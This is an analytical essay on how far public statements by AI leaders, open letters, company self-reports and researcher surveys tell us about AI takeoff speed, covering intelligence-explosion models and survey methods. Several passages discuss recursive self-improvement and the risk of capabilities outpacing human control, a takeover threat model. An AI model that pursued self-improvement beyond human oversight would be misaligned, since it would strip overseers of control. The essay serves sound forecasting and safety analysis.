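# Prominent Voices and Researcher Surveys as Evidence about AI Takeoff Speed

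## Takeoff speed and the sources of opinion about it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Some people expect this to take days, others decades. The difference matters because governments, companies and safety researchers would have only that long to react. Most of what the public hears about takeoff speed comes from a small number of famous scientists and company heads, but larger, less visible groups have also given their views to survey researchers, interviewers and the organisers of forecasting contests. Whether the well-known voices represent their profession is a separate question from whether anyone in it can predict the pace of such a change.

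### Good's argument and its modern form

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that academics mostly ignored the article at the time. His own reconstruction of the argument did much to make it respectable.

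So far, the argument implies a sequence of ever better machines, but each step could take a week or thirty years. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modeled how long the steps might take. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems running on those computers then replace the engineers. After the first doubling, the artificial engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings occur within four years in this model.

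Hardly anyone expects growth to become literally infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that much depends on how long one trip around the loop takes. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, growth never becomes infinite, however large the gain on each trip. Growth could still be very fast, though. If doublings in Solomonoff's example could never take less than three months, computers would still end up getting sixteen times faster every year.

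The current version of the argument swaps Good's single machine for a company that automates its own research (AI R&D automation, for short). It goes like this:

1. A company trains a model that can do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The company sets many copies of the model to work on its successor, alongside the human staff.
3. With so much extra labour, the company finds better training methods and better data sooner than it otherwise would.
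4. The successor can do a larger part of the research, and does it better, so the next round starts with a stronger workforce.

Part of this loop is already automated, but people are still needed to complete it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks on which AI agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026).

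A loop of this kind does not have to speed anything up. Chip designers have used computers to design better chips for decades without causing an explosion. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the outcome depends on how much a 1% improvement in AI software raises the rate of further improvement, with the number of people and chips held fixed. If the rate rises by more than 1%, each advance hastens the next and growth accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if it rises by less, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

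That figure is the sum of two effects. Old ideas directly affect the search for new ones, and better software also produces more capable AI models, which then find more improvements. If the direct effect contributed 0.2 of a percent, the effect through AI would have to contribute more than 0.8. Ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, lack the second effect, and their total is well below 1.

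Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold for AI using an index of model capability. Growth would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. This evidence suggests that the explosion has not begun, but the estimate is much too rough to rule out a future one.

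People who expect acceleration give several reasons. A company can copy a trained model, so one competent artificial researcher can quickly become many. Researchers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. AI research happens on computers and yields results that are easy to measure, so it is more likely to be automated than most work. Human ability is also probably far below the physical limit, as Chalmers points out, which leaves room for AI to surpass it.

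Against this, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list four frictions:

- Returns diminish, because researchers find the easy improvements first.
- Experiments need computing power, and a larger workforce does not bring more chips with it.
- Some tasks may resist automation, and those would then set the pace. If AI does nine tenths of a project a thousand times faster and people do the last tenth at the old speed, the whole project goes only about ten times faster. Anthropic has already met a mild case of this: Claude writes code faster than the staff can review it.
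- The largest training runs can last three months or more, which puts a floor under the length of Ord's loop.

The central technical dispute, still unsettled, is over how much these frictions slow things down. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the economists behind the 9% estimate write that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they examined and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

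### When, whether and how much

Discussions of AI forecasts often conflate three questions: when human-level AI will arrive, whether progress will then speed up, and how far and how fast it will go. A timeline answers the first question, while takeoff speed concerns the other two. Someone can expect human-level AI soon and still expect a slow takeoff, or the reverse.

Two invented forecasters, Ines and Walter, illustrate the difference between timelines and takeoff speed. Ines expects human-level AI in 2029, but she thinks shortages of chips and electricity will slow progress after that. She therefore expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work, only in 2049. Walter thinks the field still lacks several basic ideas and expects human-level AI in 2075. He expects superintelligence within eighteen months of that, because the world will by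 then own a huge stock of computers on which to run the new system. Ines combines a short timeline with a slow takeoff, and Walter does the opposite. A newspaper would probably present Ines as the radical because all her dates come first, although Walter's view of takeoff speed is the more radical one.

Chalmers held a view like Walter's in 2010. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and gave it somewhat better than even odds before 2100. Yet he thought it not unreasonable to suggest that getting from there to superintelligence would take only years, though his formal argument used the more cautious "within decades".

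Timelines and takeoff speed influence each other. If AI well below human level already speeds up research, human-level AI arrives sooner and less of the acceleration remains for the period after it, so the timeline is shorter and the takeoff more gradual. But inferring one from the other is still a mistake. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts them separately and plans to update both every quarter. In 2026 one of its forecasters moved his central estimate for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That changed his timeline, but nobody could work out from the new date alone what he expects to happen afterward.

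Acceleration also differs from fast growth. Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, when the doublings come closer together. A quantity that doubles every year grows fast but doesn't accelerate in this sense, because its growth rate stays the same. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted that AI progress would speed up "rather than stay the same, or diminish". This is a claim about acceleration, but it gives no date for human-level AI, and either a modest speed-up or an explosion would make it true.

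Even a forecaster who answers all three questions can be hard to label. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the transition might start slowly but that he expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". That could count as a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on when one considers the takeoff to have begun.

Inconsistent terminology also causes confusion. In its simplest sense, recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build still better ones. According to the METR note, Elon Musk uses the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while Anthropic reserves it for systems that can develop their successors without people. Musk could therefore say that recursive self-improvement had begun, and Anthropic could deny it, even if they agreed on the facts.

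Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary even more. The most useful is Chan and colleagues' definition, a large acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, told their interviewees that each generation of AI would build the next one faster and better, leading to exponential growth and, past some point, no need for human intervention. The large surveys of researchers use another wording. The same person could consistently say yes to one of these and no to another, so a percentage of experts who "expect an intelligence explosion" means little without the question they were asked.

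### Whose opinion each source collects

Six kinds of source carry opinions about takeoff, and they draw on different people.

| Source | Whose views it collects | How those people come to be in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Laboratory heads, famous scientists, well-known critics | They choose to speak, and they have an audience |
| Researcher surveys | Published AI researchers, in large numbers | Organisers write to authors of research papers, and some of them reply |
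| Insider interviews | Staff of the leading AI companies and academics close to the work | Interviewers approach them, often through acquaintances |
| Recruited panels | Chosen experts, and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) | Organisers select them and put a set of questions to them |
| Open platforms | Anyone who likes forecasting enough to sign up | They pick themselves, question by question |
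| Media reports | Whoever journalists quote | Reporters and editors choose, often from the people and studies above |

None of these sources is a random sample of the people who understand AI. Field and colleagues, for example, invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, about one in seven. The other 157 may hold similar views, or they may have stayed away because they find the subject silly or because their employers would rather they kept quiet. When the people heard from differ systematically from those not heard from, the resulting distortion is called a selection effect, and every row of the table has its own version.

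### Representativeness and accuracy

Each of these sources can be judged on whether its views match the spread of views among experts (representativeness) and whether its forecasts come true (accuracy). People who argue about AI often confuse the two, usually by citing a claim about representativeness, such as "most experts disagree", as if it settled what will happen.

Even a survey that perfectly captures a profession's opinion will reproduce any mistaken assumption the profession shares. Suppose 800 of 1,000 researchers expect a slow takeoff and 200 expect a fast one. A documentary maker interviews ten of them, eight of whom turn out to belong to the minority. The film badly misrepresents the profession, but if a fast takeoff then happens, its viewers will have had better warning than anyone who read a careful survey of all 1,000. Altman writes in his post that, as with any new field,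 "most expert predictions have been wrong so far".

One correct forecast does not show that the forecaster knew more than others. If ten people name ten different years, one of them may well be right by chance. It is also hard to judge whether a source represents expert opinion, because somebody must first decide who the experts are. Conference authors, company researchers and economists who study innovation could all qualify, and a source can reflect the views of one group but not the others.

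The accuracy of takeoff forecasts is especially hard to test, as Good's case shows. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, in a passage that the quotation site organism.earth reproduces. No such machine appeared. That counts only somewhat against his timeline, since a forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten not to happen. It doesn't affect his claim about an intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after someone builds the machine. Events can settle a takeoff forecast only once human-level AI exists. Until then, the best available test is how well the same people or methods did on AI questions that have already been settled.

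Both tests require summarizing many answers in a few numbers. Suppose five experts estimate the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence at 1, 2, 10, 30 and 200 years. The median, or middle answer, is 10 years. The mean, or average, is almost 49 years, which is higher than four of the five estimates. If the most sceptical expert changes their answer from 200 years to 2,000, the mean rises to about 409 years while the median stays at 10. If any expert answers "never", the mean can't be calculated. For these reasons the median is usually the better summary of forecasts about AI.

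The median doesn't show how much experts disagree. Five experts who answered 9, 9, 10, 11 and 12 years would also have a median of 10, but they would nearly agree, while the original five disagree widely. The two groups differ in spread, which is how far apart the answers are. Spread also matters when judging whether a famous person's view is representative. Someone in the original group who says "one year" is far from the median but is still one of the five experts. To call that person unrepresentative, one has to know how many experts share the view and whether the public hears from them more often than their numbers warrant.

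Disagreement among experts is also different from one expert's uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is that takeoff will take ten years may still see a one-in-five chance that it takes less than two. Interviews and headlines tend to report the best guess and leave out the one-in-five chance, which matters more to anyone preparing for a fast takeoff.

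## What prominent figures and companies have said

Prominent people rarely give a complete forecast of takeoff. Some name a date for a certain level of AI without saying how fast things will go afterwards, while others predict a speed-up without saying how large. They also differ in how much they commit to. If someone gives a 60% chance, others can later compare it with events, whereas someone who says "it could happen" has claimed only that it is possible. A company head who says "we aim to build it by 2028" has announced a goal, and may privately think success likely or unlikely.

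### Company leaders

The clearest numerical forecast is from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave at least a 60% chance that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Import AI 455*, May 2026). He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gave a 30% chance by 2027.

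Clark bases his estimate on public tests. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Progress looks less complete on PostTrainBench, where AI systems further train a small model. The best system scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for human teams. Clark also grants that AI cannot yet come up with radically new ideas. His estimate depends on the view that it mostly doesn't need to, because AI researchers spend most of their time scaling up a working system and fixing what breaks. Someone who thinks rare big ideas matter more would have reason to give a lower estimate.

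Clark's 60% figure concerns timing. He writes only two things about the pace afterwards: that uncreative systems would improve themselves more slowly than creative ones, and that the period after full automation is nearly impossible to forecast. He was bolder in March 2025, when *Import AI 406* (Clark, 2025) introduced work by the research organisation Forethought under a headline saying that AI would probably automate AI research and that this would lead to a "software explosion". Fifteen months later he told Axios only that progress would speed up. A journalist could accurately quote Clark for a probability with no speed attached, an explosion with no date, or a mild acceleration.

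In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up the company's work on its next models. He also wrote that the point at which one generation builds the next by itself might be only a year or two away, but he gave no probability for this.

OpenAI's best-known dates are goals that Sam Altman announced in October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. In his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he declared that the takeoff had started and called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he expected people to experience the change as gradual. A year later he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation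 that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Their request suggests that they think AI development could accelerate dangerously, but it doesn't show how likely either man thinks that is.

Pachocki opens his essay *An Alien Mind* by recalling a night in mid-2023 when early results with reasoning models persuaded him that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would appear within his lifetime. That prediction is compatible with a takeoff lasting anywhere from days to decades.

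Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity, a loose term for the point beyond which AI-driven change becomes too fast to foresee. He attached no date or rate to the claim, so almost nothing that happens could prove him wrong. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more careful at the World Economic Forum that month. He gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, using a demanding definition: a system with all human cognitive abilities. He made no forecast about acceleration and said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without people in it.

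### The paper by Chan and colleagues

The most detailed public case that several of these people have endorsed appeared in September. Its 22 authors include Pachocki and Clark, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are two of the most famous scientists in the field, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers also signed, and a few of the 22 had previously argued that a software-driven explosion was possible.

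Chan and colleagues divide the feedback loop into two parts. First, AI systems that match expert researchers would vastly enlarge the research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a person's full day of work. That would be equivalent to 20 million artificial researchers, though they say the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. Second, this workforce would build better AI systems, which would amount to a still larger workforce.

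Whether the second part leads to an explosion depends on whether the growing workforce can make up for diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a ratio:

r = λ / β

Here λ is the percentage by which 1% more research labour raises the growth rate of software quality, and β is the percentage by which 1% better software lowers it. After full automation, labour grows in step with software quality, so the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. In earlier work, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

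Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

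The 17 months begin only when AI has taken over all of AI research, and nobody knows when that will be, so this result is not a prediction that AI progress will be ten times faster by early 2028. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. The value of r is very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which no acceleration occurs. If β exceeded λ by 0.1, each doubling would take 7% longer than the one before.

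The estimates of r may be too high, because the historical data come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, and some of the progress credited to better software may be due to hardware. They may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. The underlying equations have been shown to work only for industries that grow by a few percent a year, so applying them to an intelligence explosion is a big extrapolation.

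The evidence on computing power is mixed. If researchers' experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion, however many artificial researchers a company employs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If small experiments are a good guide to large systems, computing power limits progress much less. Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from very small runs, but some methods that work at small scale matter little at large scale, and vice versa. Chan and colleagues leave open how well small experiments predict the behavior of large systems.

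Their conclusion is correspondingly modest. They find a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with existing evidence and write that automation "might soon" trigger one, but they give no probability. They are much firmer about the timing of automation, writing that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research work within a few years and possibly all of it.

The paper shows that Hinton, Bengio and senior people at two leading companies consider an intelligence explosion plausible enough for governments to prepare for it now. It doesn't show how likely each of them thinks an explosion is, because a text with 22 authors has to be acceptable to the most cautious of them. Hinton may privately think an explosion nearly certain or quite unlikely. His best-known personal estimate, from May 2023, was that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, and he said he had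 little confidence in it. That estimate was only about timing.

### Collective statements

Far more people have signed shorter texts. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of a few sentences, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, but there is "a real risk" of capabilities outpacing human understanding and control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

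Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the total eventually passed 1,350.

That number is impressive for a group of competitors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but the signatories are a small share of the companies' staff. thezvi quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts from the day of publication, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Senior people signed at much higher rates. Not all the signatories were researchers. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list that evening. Its 1,134 entries include a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive for public-sector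 sales, and 267 are anonymous.

A signature shows that someone considers the risk of rapid acceleration large enough to justify preparing for it, but not how large they think the risk is or when they expect it. An employee who gives an intelligence explosion a 90% chance by 2028 and a colleague who gives it 5% by 2040 could both sign, since 5% is a lot for an event that might escape human control. The lack of a signature reveals even less, because an employee may have disagreed, distrusted the government, worried about their job or missed the email.

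The 70 comments on akrolsmir's copy show how varied the views behind the signatures are:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming loop to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.
- Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, reports that the models have significantly increased his team's rate of progress. He isn't sure "if or where it tops out".
- His colleague Jeremy Hadfield doesn't consider the present pace dangerous, but thinks that accelerating AI research could make it so over the next couple of years.
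- Michael Tontchev of Meta expects superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years, and says nothing about the speed of progress after that.
- An anonymous Anthropic employee writes that people inside the companies disagree about whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

Others signed despite doubts about the proposal itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who is not sure automated research is the right thing to pace, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who fears a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good. Only a handful of the 70 gave any estimate in years.

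thezvi concludes that many employees of the major labs expect automated research to accelerate progress soon and are terrified of what comes next. The comments bear that out for some of them, though people who feel strongly are also more likely to leave a comment. For the more than a thousand who signed without one, the wording of the statement is all there is to go on. That wording, as thezvi points out, lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

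The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is even less informative about takeoff speed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Five Nobel laureates signed the statement, and the AI Safety Newsletter counts more than 50,000 signatories in total. The text contains no forecast, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2100, after a takeoff lasting decades, could agree with all of it.

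These documents also come partly from the same people. Clark and Pachocki each published essays of their own, helped write the paper with Hinton and Bengio, and signed "Pacing the Frontier". Treating the essays, the paper and the statement as separate evidence would therefore count their views three times.

### What companies report about their own research

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the companies should be able to see it in their own work. In May 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more about this, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, and a month later it released *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro. The typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a poll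 of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the latest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make AI progress eight times faster, because slower tasks would limit overall progress. A researcher who spends 40% of their time coding would get only about 1.5 times as much done. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that coding becomes a smaller part of the staff's work as AI takes it over. The remaining tasks may be long and messy, and AI could lag on those by many years.

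Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more relevant, because people still mostly do that part of the work themselves. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Chan and colleagues cite a later and more informative figure from the company, the share of its research and engineering work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

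Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thinks is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still choose directions and judge results, and Anthropic thinks the evidence currently points to this one. In the third, which it calls plausible, AI systems build their successors on their own. This sounds more cautious than Clark's estimate, published only a month earlier, of a 60% chance of full automation within three years. The two views are compatible if the company passes through the second future on its way to the third, but someone who read only the official document would not guess that Clark, one of its two authors, considers full automation that likely.

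Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

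This is better evidence about acceleration than any count of lines of code, because the index measures how good the models are rather than how busy the engineers were. But it comes from a single company, and other measures give different results. Anthropic points out that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months before. According to Wiblin, a broad index by the research group Epoch AI has been rising two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. However, a rate of progress that rises once and then holds steady is not yet an explosion, and a new training method could cause such a rise without any self-improvement.

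Weeks after the DeepMind report, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict it. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in November 2026 (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, not necessarily on its own. The two statements could both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its usual pace, and that help would be a major factor in steady progress. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview. Without new figures from the company, the October measurements deserve more weight than the November remark.

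OpenAI has made an automated researcher its official goal. In a post on its research that Fortune covered in September, the company admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Sceptics and the range of opinion

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea of a sudden takeoff. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said that AGI would not be an event. He thinks machines still have to learn how the physical world works and how to remember, reason and plan, and that researchers will solve these problems gradually. He predicts this outright, unlike Chan and colleagues, who raise a possibility.

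François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, disputed the feedback loop itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries and instruments help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he thought science advances at a roughly constant pace, despite having far more scientists than it used to, because each new result takes more effort than the last. The parameter r is an attempt to measure these diminishing returns. The central estimates published since then weigh against his view for AI research, but their ranges reach down to 0.38, so they hardly refute it.

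Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, has mostly argued about timing. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do eight out of ten demanding tasks, including writing prize-worthy books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if Marcus loses the bet, he could still be right that no intelligence explosion will follow.

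Some academics doubt the companies more than the theory. When Anthropic published its report, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained of a "hype train", and others also suggested that commercial motives lie behind such warnings. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that things might or might not speed up. His remark is hard to distinguish from Hassabis's view that it remains to be seen whether the loop will close, though journalists would class Giansiracusa as a sceptic.

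| Who and when | What they said | Subject | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its successor unaided by the end of 2028 | Timing | Probability, at least 60% |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI already speeds up the work and may build the next generation alone in a year or two | Both | Possibility |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Timing | Goal |
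| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI by the end of the decade | Timing | Probability, 50% |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | The loop may or may not close without people | Acceleration | Possibility |
| Musk, January 2026 | We have entered the singularity | Unclear | Assertion |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Machines smarter than people within his lifetime | Timing | Flat prediction |
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI surpasses human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | Timing | Range, held with little confidence |
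| Chan and colleagues, September 2026, with Hinton and Bengio | Automated research might soon trigger an explosion | Both | Possibility |
| LeCun, March 2024 | AGI will come gradually and not as an event | Acceleration | Flat prediction |
| Chollet, 2017 | Diminishing returns cancel self-improvement | Acceleration | Flat prediction |
| Marcus, December 2024 | AI fails at least three of ten hard tasks through 2027 | Timing | Bet |

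Nobody in the table gives a probability for acceleration. The only two percentages concern dates, and the people who talk about speed either call a fast takeoff possible or rule it out. Individuals also change their views. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, for example, went from calling AI agents "slop" to marvelling at them within two months in late 2025.

People also disagree within industry and within academia. Amodei and Hassabis both head leading AI laboratories, but only Amodei has suggested that the loop may close within a year or two. Among the scientists, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have signed a warning about an intelligence explosion, while LeCun says that nothing so sudden will happen.

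## Large surveys of AI researchers

Prominent people rarely put a probability on acceleration, but survey organisers have asked hundreds of less famous researchers to do so. The most important of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Her team asked AI researchers almost identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the fullest account, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

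That date is a little misleading, because the newest answers in the paper come from October 2023. They predate reasoning models and coding agents, so they also predate most of the evidence that Clark and Anthropic now cite. The team ran another wave in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026.

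### How the survey works

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey almost exactly. Both times the team contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 it contacted a random half of them, because another survey was using the other half, and 738 people (17%) responded. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, some of which cover a wider range of AI research. It collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. AI Impacts says the 2016 response rate was somewhat higher.

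The team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded so much more often that the team then extended the offer to everyone. The typical respondent took about 16 minutes. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts acknowledged that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked respondents for their current best guesses. The answers are quick guesses by well-informed people, few of whom will have built a model of takeoff beforehand.

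To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023, 1,714 gave usable answers about when machines could do all tasks and 774 about when they could do all occupations, but only about 300 answered each question on an intelligence explosion, which are the questions that bear on takeoff speed. Because the selection was random, the smaller group should resemble the larger one, but its results are less precise. With 300 answers, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

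Each respondent who answers about dates provides three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points to estimate a probability for every year. It then combines the responses into a single forecast by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

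Averaging the years would not work, because some people answer "never", which the team recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculated from the raw data that the plain average of the answers on when all occupations would have a 50% chance of being automatable is about 784,000 years. The team averages probabilities instead, so a "never" counts as roughly 0% in every year.

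This method has its own drawback, which is that the average can be a probability no respondent believes. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2043 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%. Responses to the question about all occupations were similarly split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

Adamczewski also objects to the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and in bad cases it misses one of them badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every point, though, the overall forecast hardly changed. Using the median instead of the average makes more difference, but Adamczewski is very unsure which is better.

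None of this affects the questions about an intelligence explosion. People answered those directly with a probability, and the team reports the median.

### What researchers said about an intelligence explosion

In one question, respondents rate how likely it is that a feedback argument is "broadly correct" by choosing one of five probability ranges. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

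The other questions ask respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already exists. The survey defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. Respondents then estimate the chances that, within 2 years and within 30 years, global technological progress will become dramatically faster and that AI will be vastly better than people at all professions.

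The medians come from an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), with the number of people who answered in brackets:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
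| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave it substantial credence. That seems right, although the same table could support different headlines, because an even chance that the feedback argument is correct sounds much more dramatic than a 20% chance of rapid change within two years.

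Most of the apparent conflict comes from the different periods. The argument allows almost five years, and the survey has no figure for five years after HLMI, but the 20% for two years and 80% for 30 years allow a rough estimate. If the extra 60 points build up evenly between year 2 and year 30, the chance at five years is about 26%. If the chance per year instead stays as high as it was in the first two years, the figure is 43%. The second assumption is too generous, since it also implies a 96% chance after 30 years, well above the survey's 80%. A reasonable estimate is therefore around a third, which is still a little below the 41–60% range.

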